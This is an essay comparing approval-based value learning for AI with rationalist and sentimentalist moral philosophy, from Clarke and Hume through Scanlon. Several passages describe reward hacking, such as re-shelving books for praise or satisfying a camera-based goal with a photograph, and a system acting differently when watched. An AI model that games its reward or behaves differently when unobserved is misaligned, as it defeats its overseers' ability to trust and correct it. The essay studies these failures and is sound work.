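# Learning values from human approval and disapproval, compared with accounts of value as rational relations

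## What would it mean for a machine to learn values from approval and disapproval?

Much of a child's moral education consists of other people's approval and disapproval. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) propose that a machine could acquire values in a similar way, by recording how people react to what it does, learning to predict those reactions, and choosing actions it expects people to approve of. The appeal is mostly practical, because nobody has managed to write human values down precisely enough to program them, but almost anyone can respond to an action with "good" or "no". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes such methods as indirect, because designers supply examples of good conduct and leave the principles unstated. The proposal also raises an old dispute in moral philosophy about whether value depends on what people feel or on relations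 that reason can discover.

An approval signal is any human reaction for or against something, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a spoken "no", a smile or a frown, that a machine can record. For example, a family's cleaning robot tidies the desk in the study on Monday, and the mother praises it. On Tuesday it clears the kitchen table and throws out a child's crayon drawing with the junk mail, and she scolds it.

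The machine may have learned only that this woman minds losing this picture, or it may have learned a rule against binning any paper with crayon on it. It may have learned something closer to a value, that things a child has made matter to the child, in which case it will also be careful with a clay dog the child made. Or it may have learned how to avoid a scolding, which it could do equally well by pushing the drawing to the bottom of the bin or by rescuing it.

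The two signals fit all of these. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, compares the problem to a standard case in the philosophy of mind. A frog snaps at a small dark metal ball flying past. Its brain may have been registering a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing, and on the last description the frog made no mistake. Petersen finds the same uncertainty in a machine whose reward depends on its cameras detecting heaps of paperclips. Its goal could be paperclips or pictures of paperclips, and a photograph taped over the lens would completely satisfy the second goal. He suggests using many kinds of signals (laughter, contented sighs and volunteered reports as well as smiles) so that superficial interpretations no longer fit, though he calls the proposal the barest outline. A hundred more reactions, to clay dogs and old newspapers, would probably eliminate the crayon rule.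 They would be much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant has learned to avoid scoldings, since every scolding is consistent with it.

How widely a learner applies a lesson also depends on which things it treats as alike, so an assistant that classes the drawing only as paper starts at a disadvantage. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) had AI agents choose repeatedly among described actions, with rewards that reflected people's value judgements of the action chosen. Agents that represented the actions as similar or different in the way people do generalised better and did less harm while learning.

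### Policy, reward and reward model

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A household robot's policy determines, for example, whether it leaves a drawing on the table or throws it away when nobody is in the room. Reward is a number that the system receives after acting, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy so that it collects more reward over time. In the simplest version, praise counts as plus one and a scolding as minus one. Because no family will rate every movement of a robot, designers often add a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour, and use its predictions as the reward in training.

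In this field, "value" means the future reward that an action or state predicts, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary sense of the word. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with honey. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value only because it leads to honey. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and came to rate its queen above its knights, but would still give up the queen at once for a win. If a scolding is simply a negative reward, sparing drawings has the same kind of value for the assistant as the queen has for AlphaZero, and the assistant could give it up as soon as it stopped being useful.

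### Three uses of approval

Designers and philosophers who appeal to approval may intend quite different uses for it, and the differences become clear when nobody is there to react. Suppose the family goes away for the weekend and leaves the assistant alone with a box of the child's old drawings in the hall. The parents would be glad to be rid of the box if they thought about it, but the child still opens it some evenings, and the assistant has seen her do it.

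One way to use approval is as the reward that training increases. An assistant that pursues praise gains nothing by clearing the hall on Saturday, so it waits until Sunday evening, when the parents will see it carry the box out. David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest something close to this in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. They suggest using people's reported satisfaction to adjust a system's reward function, with user feedback as the top-level goal.

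Approval as standard is the claim that a thing is valuable because people approve of it, or would. Without the "would", an act that nobody ever heard about could be neither good nor bad. An assistant built to this standard, with the parents as the people whose approval counts, doesn't need them to see what it does. It predicts that they would approve of throwing the box away and does so on Saturday morning. By this standard, it has made no mistake if its prediction was right.

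If approval is evidence of value, the parents' likely approval is a fallible sign of a value that something else determines. Their approval counts in favour of clearing the hall. But the child's evenings with the box are also evidence, and the assistant can conclude from them that the parents would be approving of something they hadn't noticed, so it keeps the box and asks.

These are pure cases, and a real system may not match any of them. Reward shapes a system's policy but may not become the system's goal. Once an assistant stops learning, it will keep behaving the way training left it, whether or not anyone is watching, unless its policy responds differently when it is watched.

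Only treating approval and disapproval as evidence leaves much room for the idea that a machine learns what is worth doing for its own sake. As Petersen explains, correcting a goal by feedback is difficult to make sense of because it means measuring the goal against a further standard, which was then the real goal all along. He borrows a partial solution from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a machine whose fixed goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. Any human reaction can be evidence about what the envelope contains, so the machine's beliefs about those values can change while its goal stays the same.

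Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people treat approval as evidence too, and that they would learn badly if they didn't. A father praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she treats his praise only as a reward, she has no reason to share once he is out of the room. She may instead take it as information, in which case she might suppose that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, or she might come to care about sharing itself, which psychologists call internalisation. Either way, she would still have a reason to share when he is away.

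Experiments support the claim about teachers. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) starts with parents who give their two-year-old candy for using the toilet. They could expect him to conclude that using the toilet is correct, or that it is a good way to get candy. To find out which kind of learner people have in mind, the researchers asked participants to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house. If the trainer gives a biscuit for every step along the path, a dog that takes biscuits to mean "correct" soon gets home, while a dog that maximises biscuits does better by going back and repeating the rewarded stretch forever. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured feedback suited to the first kind of dog. In an earlier experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, some of the dogs used ordinary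 reinforcement learning and doubled back for more rewards, and participants kept rewarding them.

Suppose a household assistant is praised for each book it shelves, so it takes the books down to shelve them again. Its owners gave praise carefully and consistently to show it what they wanted, but it treated the praise as a reward to collect. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports a related result for disapproval: people expect a punishment that carries a message but leaves the offender no worse off, such as a scolding, to work as well as one that does make the offender worse off. These studies support the view that teachers intend approval as evidence rather than as reward, but they don't settle what it is evidence of. In the 2019 study's formal model, the learner infers which behaviour the teacher is trying to teach, and that behaviour may be the wrong one.

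### Feeling, judgement and reaction

"Approval" can also mean either a feeling or a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with a French handyman who spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The neighbour gives him nothing, not even lunch. A few days later the neighbour invites him to take a scuba course together, hears that he can't afford it, and goes alone. Most readers have a bad feeling about the neighbour (a sentiment) and also think that he acted wrongly (a judgement). How the two are connected is the central question for sentimentalism, the view that moral distinctions depend on feelings of approval and disapproval.

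The household assistant can observe only the mother's outward reaction, not her sentiment or her judgement. When she finds the drawing in the bin, she feels a flash of anger and says a sharp "no", which the assistant records. A minute later she may judge that the fault was hers, for leaving the drawing among the junk mail. If there had been guests at the table, she might have smiled and said that it didn't matter. Sentiment, judgement and outward reaction usually go together, so a learner can use the reaction as evidence of the other two.

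The same reaction can also express different things. The mother frowns at the noise of the vacuum cleaner too, but she doesn't think the noise is wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt traces moral judgements to flashes of liking and disliking, and the encyclopedia objects that people don't regard everything they dislike as immoral. David Hume, the best-known sentimentalist, separated moral feelings from other likes and dislikes by counting a feeling as moral only when we consider a character apart from our own interest. A machine that relies on a microphone in the kitchen can't determine whether the mother's reaction meets that condition.

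### Predicting approval and being moved by it

A program that only predicted the mother's reactions, however accurately, would have no values. Its predictions could be used to harm her as easily as to help her. A reward model on its own is a predictor of this kind. A system has values only if the predictions affect what it does, and they can do so in more than one way.

Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh seldom gives an actual rating and need not be present. Arthur makes no effort to influence the ratings. If a drawing is already in the bin, an assistant that works to prevent scoldings might hide it under the potato peelings. An assistant like Arthur would expect the mother to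 rate hiding the drawing badly if she understood what it was doing and thought it over.

The rating that Arthur predicts is a considered judgement, not an immediate reaction such as a smile or a sharp word. In *Abstract approval-direction* Christiano makes this explicit by adding "upon reflection" to the definition. The design still needs a way to get from recorded reactions to reflective ratings, and Christiano is less comfortable with versions that must learn what approval is from examples alone. He also grants that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions.

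In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes conjectures that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward" that makes us feel good when someone who is paying attention to us seems pleased. On his account, the reward also operates when we merely imagine what that person would think, so people take pride in following a norm even when nobody is watching. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he expects that the robot would instead acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules". He thinks this difference arises because the human reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, while almost all reward functions in the reinforcement-learning literature respond to outward behaviour. Byrnes says the details of this hypothesis about the brain are not yet worked out. He adds that today's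 language models, which learn largely by imitating human writing, do show some of the human pattern, but he takes no position on whether it would last in more powerful ones.

### The rival view

On the rational-relations account, value either consists in relations that reason can discover or is known through them. The term "rational relations" has two senses. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, meant relations between acts and circumstances. Some acts fit a situation and others do not, and we can see this by understanding the situation, much as we see that two figures are in proportion. Binning the drawing would then be an unfitting way to treat something a child has made and cares about, whether or not anybody objects. In the other sense, the relations hold among values themselves. One value can be a means to another, two values can be inconsistent, and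 someone who makes a judgement about the drawing is committed to a similar judgement about the clay dog unless there is some relevant difference.

Sentimentalists and defenders of rational relations disagree about what value is, in particular whether it would exist without human feelings, and about how we know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these questions are logically independent, so mixed positions are possible. Someone can hold that throwing away the drawing is wrong whatever anyone feels, and still think that the mother's anger is the best clue a robot will get. But *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that "values" can mean what people actually value, which observation can establish, or what is ethically right. A machine that infers what is right from what people value, without further argument, commits the naturalistic fallacy.

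The third disagreement is about what a machine would need as input. If approval is the standard, the machine needs people's reactions and enough understanding of people to predict the reactions it hasn't seen. If Clarke was right, it needs an accurate description of the circumstances and some ability to recognise what fits them, and it could in principle do without people's reactions. If value lies in relations among values, the machine needs less, but those relations can't be the only input, because consistency and means-end reasoning have to start from values it already has. Petersen's proposal starts from simple built-in rewards and aversions, which might correspond to people's judgements of right and wrong in particular cases, and uses reasoning about coherence to combine them into something more general.

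## Does value consist in relations that reason can discover, or in what people approve of?

Clarke worked out his idea of fitness in lectures he gave in 1704 and 1705, in a series Robert Boyle had established to promote natural religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* says he became one of the best-known philosophers in England. The second set of lectures came out as a book in 1706, and its moral theory is in *Proposition I*, which is online at CCEL.

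Clarke derives fitness from the fact that things differ and therefore stand in different relations to one another. He repeatedly compares this to mathematics, where anyone who knows some geometry can see that a square is twice the size of a triangle with the same base and height. His moral examples are very general. One is that if an innocent man's life is in your power, it is fitter to save him than to let him die, even if you have never promised him anything.

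Clarke's main opponent was Thomas Hobbes, who held that nothing is just or unjust until people make agreements. Clarke argues from Hobbes's own premises. Hobbes thinks that without agreements people would destroy each other, and that it is reasonable to make agreements to prevent this. But if mutual destruction is bad enough to be worth preventing, it was already bad before anyone agreed to anything. Likewise, if nothing is better than anything else until a law makes it so, no lawmaker has a reason to pass one law rather than its opposite.

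The same argument applies to approval. If nothing is better than anything else until people approve of it, they seem to have no reason to approve of saving the innocent man rather than killing him. A sentimentalist can answer that they need no reason, because human nature makes them approve of the rescue and recoil from the killing. John Balguy, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists with Clarke among the rationalists, objected to this kind of answer in *The Foundation of Moral Goodness* (1728). He argued that our instincts might have been different, or even the opposite of what they are, so a virtue that depends on them is arbitrary.

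Clarke works out the case of equity most fully. If I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, I also judge it reasonable for me to do it for you when our places are reversed. To deny this, he says, is like holding that two and three equal five but five doesn't equal two and three. The rule takes account of differences in circumstances, so a magistrate sentencing a criminal should ask what he would have to admit was fair if he were in the dock, not what fear would make him want. Here Clarke uses rational relations in both senses, since the fitness of an act to its circumstances depends partly on consistency between judgements. Consistency isn't enough, though, because someone who thinks it reasonable for everyone to cheat everyone, himself included, is also consistent. Against that view, Clarke has to fall back on the claim that honest dealing is evidently fitter.

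Clarke admits that, while anyone who follows a mathematical proof must accept its conclusion, a person can see what is right and still refuse to do it. He blames such refusals on passion, self-interest and bad habits. In a mind free of these, he thinks, seeing what was fit would be enough to determine the will.

In Clarke's account, approval plays no part in making an act fit, but he relies on it heavily as evidence of fitness. He gives most weight to how people judge others when they have nothing to gain or lose. Wicked people commend honesty in others. A man who has profited from a betrayal still dislikes the traitor. Readers of ancient history, who have no stake in the events, admire some of the people and detest others. Clarke concludes that the mind recognises fitness much as it recognises a truth of geometry. A sentimentalist would explain this agreement in people's judgements by shared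 human feelings, so it doesn't decide between the two theories.

### Wollaston and Price

Clarke compared wrongdoing with contradiction, and William Wollaston, a clergyman whose *The Religion of Nature Delineated* appeared in 1722, took the comparison literally. In *Of Moral Good and Evil*, which Standard Ebooks republishes, he argues that actions have meanings and can therefore be true or false. Soldiers who fire on approaching men declare by firing that the men are enemies. If the men are friends, the declaration is false, even if the soldiers made an honest mistake. A man who breaks a promise acts as if he had never made it, and so denies something true. Wollaston thinks that treating a man as if he were a post, as cruel people do when they act as though he felt nothing, is no less absurd than talking to a post as if it were a man.

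On this theory, an act that denies a truth cannot be right if the agent can distinguish, choose and act for itself. Wollaston adds that a being without these abilities "can be but a machine", with no morals.

Hume ridicules Wollaston's theory in a long footnote to *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He takes the theory to mean that an act is wrong because it leads other people to draw false conclusions. In that case, an adulterer who shuts the windows or a thief whom nobody notices does nothing wrong. This isn't quite fair to Wollaston, for whom a man who breaks his promise contradicts a fact whether or not anyone is looking. Two of Hume's other objections are harder to answer. First, someone who uses another person's goods falsely declares them to be his own only if property already exists, so the theory assumes some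 of the morality that it should explain. Second, Wollaston still has to explain why it is wrong to deny a truth. Hume also points out that truth and falsehood have no degrees, so if vice were a kind of falsehood, all vices would be equally bad.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister, mathematician and friend of Hume's, avoids these problems by refusing to explain wrongness in terms of anything else. In *How Do We Know What's Right?*, an abridgement of a book he first published in 1758, he holds that right and wrong are simple ideas, which can be defined only by synonyms. If they are simple, we must perceive them directly, and Price says the power of the mind that perceives them is the understanding.

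For this answer to work, Price has to show that the understanding can supply ideas of its own, since John Locke and Hume had traced all ideas back to experience. He points out that the eye can't judge harmony and the ear can't judge colour, yet we compare sounds with colours and notice that they are two different things. The faculty that compares them isn't one of the senses, and it gives us ideas such as number and identity. He thinks we see that gratitude is right in the same way as we see that two lines are equal. We do feel pleasure at a generous act, but we feel it because we see that the act is right, just as we enjoy discovering a theorem because we see that it is true.

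Price also objects that if right and wrong were sensations, nobody could ever be mistaken about them, because one sensation is as genuine as another. Hume can reply that people correct their feelings by taking up a point of view that others can share. Price's appeal to introspection is harder to assess. He is confident that anyone who examines the idea of right will find it more like equality than like a colour, but Hume examined it and compared it to colours.

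### Does a moral belief move anyone?

Hume's most famous argument against the rationalists has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by observing that people often hold back from an act because they think it unjust, and that teaching moral rules would be pointless if the rules had no effect. He supports the second by surveying what reason can do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, reasoning is either demonstrative, as in arithmetic, or probable, as when we infer effects from causes. A merchant can use arithmetic to work out how much she owes, but the figure matters to her only because she wants to settle her debts. I can learn from experience that a certain fruit is good for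 my health, but I won't eat it for that reason unless I want to be healthy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* finds several weak points in this argument. It works only if the first premise means that a moral judgement moves us without the help of any further passion, and Hume doesn't support so strong a claim. The second premise conflicts with another part of the *Treatise*, where he seems to say that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause the passions that make us act. The step to the conclusion relies on a doubtful principle, that if one thing can't produce an effect by itself, it can't produce something else that does. Bees, for example, can't sweeten tea, but they make honey, which can.

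A rationalist can also reject the second premise. Price believes that there are some ends that every being desires as soon as it perceives them, and he asks whether a purely intelligent being wouldn't approve of securing happiness that was within its reach. Hume, anticipating this kind of reply from Clarke's readers, says that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it. The rationalists claim that the same eternal relations bind every rational mind, including God's, so they must show that recognising these relations affects the will in the same way in all these minds, however else they differ. That would be a claim about cause and effect, which in Hume's view only experience can establish.

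Michael Smith takes up this challenge in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He analyses the belief that an act is right as a belief about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and believes that she would want to return it if she were fully rational. If she has no desire to return it, she is irrational by her own standards. In a rational person, then, the belief produces the desire. Smith accepts Hume's view that every action requires a desire, and rejects only the claim that a belief can never produce one. His account requires fully rational people to end up with the same desires, whatever desires they start from, and he does not claim to have proved that they would. If they wouldn't, the account would provide no single set of moral facts for a machine, or anyone else, to learn.

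The rationalist could instead give up the first premise and say that someone can recognise an obligation and feel no pull towards meeting it. This position, called externalism, blocks Hume's argument, but Clarke and Price could hardly accept it, since they thought that a properly functioning mind would be moved by the obligations it recognised.

### Can an action be contrary to reason?

Hume has a second argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on what causes people to act. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, and something can be true or false only if it represents the way things are, accurately or not. A belief about China represents China, but anger, thirst and the act of picking up a stone don't represent anything. So passions and actions can't be true or false, and therefore can't be contrary to reason. But actions can deserve praise or blame, so Hume infers that being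 blameable is not the same as being unreasonable.

Hume allows that we loosely call an action unreasonable when it results from a mistaken belief. A man might see a fruit in the distance, wrongly suppose that it tastes good, and then pick a hopeless way of getting to it. He is mistaken about what to want and how to get it, but nobody would call him wicked for either mistake. Hume thinks these are the only two kinds of mistake that a judgement can contribute to an action.

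The argument is a serious problem for Wollaston, who thought that actions are true or false. It is a much smaller problem for Price, who needs only moral statements to be objects of reason. Throwing away a child's drawing isn't true or false, but the statement that doing so was wrong may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two rationalist claims that Hume tends to conflate: that reason discovers what is right, and that an act's rightness consists in its being reasonable. Hume's conclusion about passions and actions bears directly on the second claim, which someone could give up while keeping the first.

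Thomas Reid argued in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that approval itself contains a judgement. If I say that a man acted well, my statement is about him, whereas if I say that his conduct gave me an agreeable feeling, it is about me. You can deny the first statement without accusing me of anything, but denying the second implies that I have misreported my own feelings. This is a good argument against the view that moral statements describe the speaker's feelings, which some commentators attribute to Hume. Others think Hume took moral statements to express feelings without describing them, or to describe an act as the kind that arouses approval in a suitably placed spectator. On the last reading, the statement is about the act, so Reid's contrast doesn't count against it.

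Hume's view of unreasonable actions also affects the other sense of rational relations, that of relations among values themselves. He wrote that a man who would sooner let the whole world perish than suffer a scratch on his finger does not offend against reason. On his view, reason can't evaluate anyone's ultimate ends. Commentators disagree about whether he thought reason at least requires us to take the known means to our ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never explicitly says. If reason doesn't require this, then a person who wants to keep the drawings safe, knows that this means closing the window, and still leaves it open in the rain is acting oddly but not against reason.

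### The sapling that kills its parent

Hume's argument against Clarke's eternal relations is more detailed. The understanding has two operations, comparing ideas and inferring matters of fact. The rationalists claim that morality can be proved in the way geometry can, and everyone agrees that no matter of fact can be proved that way. So if the rationalists are right, morality must consist in relations between ideas. Hume then argues as follows.

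1. Only four relations allow of proof: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity or number.
2. All four hold among lifeless objects as well as among people and their actions.
3. If virtue and vice consisted in these relations, lifeless objects would be virtuous and vicious.
4. They are not, so virtue and vice do not consist in these relations.

To illustrate, Hume supposes that an oak drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys its parent. The oak causes the sapling to exist and the sapling causes the oak's destruction, which are the same relations that hold when a child murders a parent. Yet we are horrified by the murder and not by the sapling. Causation isn't one of the four relations on Hume's list, so the example goes beyond the argument it illustrates. This doesn't weaken his case, because he is inviting the rationalist to name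 any relation that is present in the murder but absent between the trees.

The obvious difference between a son who murders his father and a sapling that kills its parent oak is that the son chose to do it. Hume expects this answer, and replies that the son's will is only the cause of the killing, as the laws of matter and motion are in the sapling's case, and that the relations are the same whatever causes them. But this treats the son's choice as only a cause. The son knows that the man is his father and means to kill him, so his intention is directed at his father, while nothing in the sapling is directed at the oak.

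Hume argues that any moral relation would have to hold only between something in the mind and something outside it, never between two mental acts or two external objects. He finds it hard to imagine such a relation. Knowingly intending another person's death seems to be at least close to one. Clarke had written that a tree with good soil and plenty of sun and rain that never bears fruit is far less irregular than a rational creature that makes no return for what it has received, because only the creature is free to do otherwise.

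Hume also asks why incest is a crime among human beings but not among animals, since the relations between the parties are the same. To the reply that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong, he answers that it must already be wrong for reason to see this, so animals would have the same duties as we do without knowing it. He considered this argument "entirely decisive", but it is not if the ability to understand one's situation is part of what makes an act fit or unfit, and not only a means of finding out whether it is. Wollaston had already made this ability a condition of acting well or badly at all.

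The rationalist can also say that Hume's list of four relations is incomplete. Hume replies that he can't refute this until somebody tells him what the missing relation is. He presses the demand harder in "Concerning Moral Sentiment", an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he takes ingratitude as his test case. One person shows goodwill and the other returns ill will, which is a relation of contrariety. But returning good for evil is also a relation of contrariety, and we admire the person who does it. If the rationalist says that ingratitude is wrong because it conflicts with the rule of right, Hume asks where the rule comes from. If the answer is that reason arrives at it by examining the moral relations of actions, the explanation is circular.

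Price would reject the demand because, in his view, rightness is a simple idea and can't be broken down into anything that would satisfy it. Hume defends his own theory in a similar way. Many things besides people give us pleasure, so if virtue is whatever pleases, a bottle of wine might be virtuous. Hume answers that moral approval is a particular kind of pleasure, and that we can tell it from the pleasure of wine as easily as we can tell the pleasure of wine from that of music. He can say that it occurs when we consider a character without regard to our own interest. But he can't define the feeling any more than Price can define rightness, so both theories depend on the reader recognising something that they leave undefined.

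### Looking for the wrongness of a murder

Hume meant the sapling example to show that morality isn't a relation. To show that it isn't a matter of fact either, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the vice in it. You will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, he says, but no other fact. You find the vice only when you look inside yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval, which is a fact about you.

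The *Enquiry* develops the same idea in several ways. Euclid explained every property of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because its beauty is an effect that the figure has on people who look at it. Someone who studies a triangle uses the relations he knows to work out others that he doesn't, but Hume argues that we must know all the circumstances before we blame anyone. If we don't yet know whether a dead man was the aggressor, we have to wait before judging his killer. Once we know everything, reason has nothing left to discover, so the blame that follows must be a feeling. Oedipus didn't know that the man he killed was his father, whereas Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed, so we don't detest Nero because we know some fact that he missed.

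This gives a fair picture of how people judge, but the conclusion depends on what counts as a circumstance. A rationalist would say that after learning all the ordinary facts about Nero, we still have to work out whether they make the killing wrong. Clarke and Price deny Hume's assumption that no such relation remains to be discovered. Hume's list of what we find in a murder also leaves out the victim, though it includes the killer's state of mind. For Clarke, the killing was unfit because of the relation between the killer's purpose and an innocent person who had done him no harm.

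Hume's last consideration in the *Enquiry* is that reasons eventually run out. A man can say that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Hume concludes that ultimate ends depend on feeling alone. Lander University's *Topics Worth Investigating* challenges readers of Price with a similar argument from Adam Smith, that nothing can please for its own sake unless feeling makes it pleasing. Yet Price uses the same regress. He agrees that we approve of some actions without any further reason, but concludes that the understanding must see immediately that they are right. Hume and Price both think justification has to stop somewhere, and the regress doesn't settle whether it stops at a feeling or at something that we see to be true.

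### From "is" to "ought"

Hume ends his case against the rationalists with an observation that is now more famous than the arguments before it. He says that writers on morality start by stating what is and is not the case, then suddenly begin to say what ought and ought not to be. According to Hume, "ought" expresses a new relation, and these writers never explain how it could follow from relations so different from it.

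In the twentieth century most readers took this to mean that no set of purely factual premises can entail a moral conclusion, a principle known as Hume's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other interpretations, including one on which Hume means that we can't discover virtue and vice without some contribution from feeling. On this reading, once we have the concepts, we can draw moral conclusions from facts about how people's characters affect those around them, as Hume often does himself.

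Clarke is open to the objection when he writes as if fitness simply followed from the relations between things. If he means that we see the fitness as well as the relations, then he starts with a moral premise and makes no illegitimate inference. Price explicitly takes the second view.

A designer who starts from approval faces the same gap. She has to add the premise that a machine ought to do what people approve of, which no number of ratings could establish.

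### Reasons as relations

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, answers Hume's request for the missing relation in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). His basic moral and practical notion is a reason, which he treats as a four-place relation, R(p, x, c, a). A fact p is a reason for an agent x, in circumstances c, to do an action or hold an attitude a. For example, if nobody has told the household assistant what a child wants done with her old drawings, the fact that she still looks at them is a reason for it to keep them. If she has asked it to throw them away, the same fact may no longer be a reason to keep them.

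The sapling is not a counterexample to this account, because only a being that can respond to reasons can occupy the agent's place in the relation, and a tree can't. That actions are neither true nor false is no objection either, because Scanlon applies truth and falsity to the claim that a certain fact counts in favour of a certain action. He also agrees with the usual reading of the is-ought passage. Whether the child looks at the drawings is an ordinary question of fact. That her doing so would be a reason to keep them is a separate claim, and no further observation of the hall will establish it.

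Two of Hume's arguments still have some force. Someone who looks for wrongness among the passions and motives in a murder won't find Scanlon's relation there either. Scanlon responds that the relation was never meant to be one more item in the scene, and that we judge claims about reasons by thinking carefully about them and checking them against our other judgements. He doesn't reduce the relation to anything more familiar, so a reader dissatisfied with Price's simple idea of right may be dissatisfied with this for the same reason, though its four places make it much clearer what is supposed to be related to what.

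The argument about motivation also still holds in part. Scanlon holds that a rational agent who judges that she has a conclusive reason to do something will normally do it, without needing a separate desire. A follower of Hume will say that this builds the desire into the definition of a rational agent. For human beings the disagreement may be partly about words, since either way most people who think they should return the wallet feel some inclination to do so. A machine has such an inclination only if somebody puts it there. A program might correctly classify every action as right or wrong without those classifications affecting what it does, just as a reward model can predict ratings without acting to obtain high ones.

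### What a learner has to observe

Hume and Clarke agree more than their theories suggest about which reactions a learner should count. Both think people should know the facts before they approve or disapprove. Suppose the mother scolds the assistant because she thinks it threw the drawing away, and then discovers that the child did it herself. Hume would disregard the scolding because the mother didn't know what had happened, and Clarke would disregard it because it didn't fit what had happened. Both also distrust reactions that come from self-interest. So a record of only thumbs-up and thumbs-down is poor material on either theory, and designers would do better to also record what people knew when they reacted and what they stood to gain.

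Hume's method relies entirely on studying people's reactions. The *Enquiry* defines virtue as any quality of mind that gives a spectator the pleasing feeling of approval. Hume says it is then a plain matter of fact which actions have this effect, and we should collect them and see what they have in common. A machine could do much of this work. A follower of Clarke could in principle do without the collection, but would need some way to find out whether a machine really was recognising fitness, and in practice would compare its verdicts with those of thoughtful people. Followers of Hume and Clarke might therefore begin with the same data.

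The two views differ in practice when the data on approval run out or are unanimous. If everyone who knew the facts and had nothing to gain approved of throwing the box of drawings away, an assistant built on Hume's view would treat the matter as settled, while one built on Clarke's could still consider whether they were right.

It is also uncertain whether a machine without feelings would learn anything about morality by Hume's method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that purely rational beings would be unable to understand the difference between virtue and vice. But the encyclopedia also describes Rachel Cohon's reading, on which moral distinctions are beliefs about which character traits please or pain human spectators. Such beliefs are true or false, and a machine without feelings could get them right by watching people closely enough. Whether it would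 then know that cruelty is wrong, or only that cruelty upsets people, depends on which reading of Hume is correct and whether Hume was right about morality.

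## Whose approval counts, and under what conditions?

Hume wanted to collect people's reactions, but he didn't think everything people approve of is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no philosopher counts only the reactions people actually have, since an undetected murder would then not be wrong. Jesse Prinz, a contemporary philosopher, counts dispositions to react, so an action is wrong if some observer is disposed to disapprove of it and right if some observer is disposed to approve. But almost every action would have both a critic and an admirer somewhere, so on his view female genital cutting, for example, is both right and wrong.

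We could instead define what is wrong for a particular person, Mary, as whatever Mary would disapprove of. Mary could then make a moral mistake only by misjudging her own attitudes, and she would correct it through more introspection.

Sentimentalists therefore say more about who does the approving and in what state. Their theories fit one schema:

> x is good if and only if observers of kind O would approve of x in conditions C.

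"Good" stands in for several words here, because Hume was mainly concerned with people's characters, and later writers with actions or anything a person might value. Replacing "approve" with "disapprove" gives the corresponding account of "bad" or "wrong". Actual approval is the limiting case, in which O is whoever reacts and C is whatever state they are in. A thumbs-up button records this kind of approval. Idealised approval is the approval people would give under specified better conditions.

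### Hume's general point of view

On Hume's account, we approve of a character because we share the pleasure it gives to other people, through a process he calls sympathy. We sympathize more readily with our families than with strangers, yet we can admire an honest enemy. A generous man in prison can't help anyone, so he gives us no pleasure to share, but we think no less of him than of a generous man who is free. Hume explains both cases by saying that we correct our first feelings. We set aside our own interests, present mood and ties to the person, and consider how such a character affects the people around him.

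His reason for the correction is practical, since people without a common point of view would constantly contradict one another. When I call someone vicious, I expect my listeners to agree, and they won't if I am only reporting how that person looks from my own position.

Suppose the household assistant watches two boys shove each other off a swing, and each mother scolds the other's son. In Hume's terms, neither scolding is yet a moral judgement. The assistant needs to know which boy belongs to which mother and how other children fare around each boy, most of which it can observe. It can't observe what the mothers would think if they set aside their partiality to their own sons, but it may get close by asking a parent whose child wasn't there.

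For Hume, O is any ordinary human being with a capacity for sympathy. But some people may have less of this capacity than others. Sophie de Grouchy, who wrote about sympathy in 1798, thought that it draws on memories of one's own suffering, and that privileged people who had escaped hardship would lack compassion. If she was right, raters recruited only from privileged people would give a machine a poor record of the general point of view, even if they honestly set their own interests aside.

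### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, explains approval by a more imaginative kind of sympathy than Hume's. I picture myself in your position, compare what I would feel with what you seem to feel, and approve if the two roughly match. To judge whether you deserve reward or punishment, I consider whether I can share the gratitude or resentment of the people you affected, and whether I can sympathize with your motives. Smith's O is an impartial and well-informed spectator, whom each of us can imagine when judging our own conduct.

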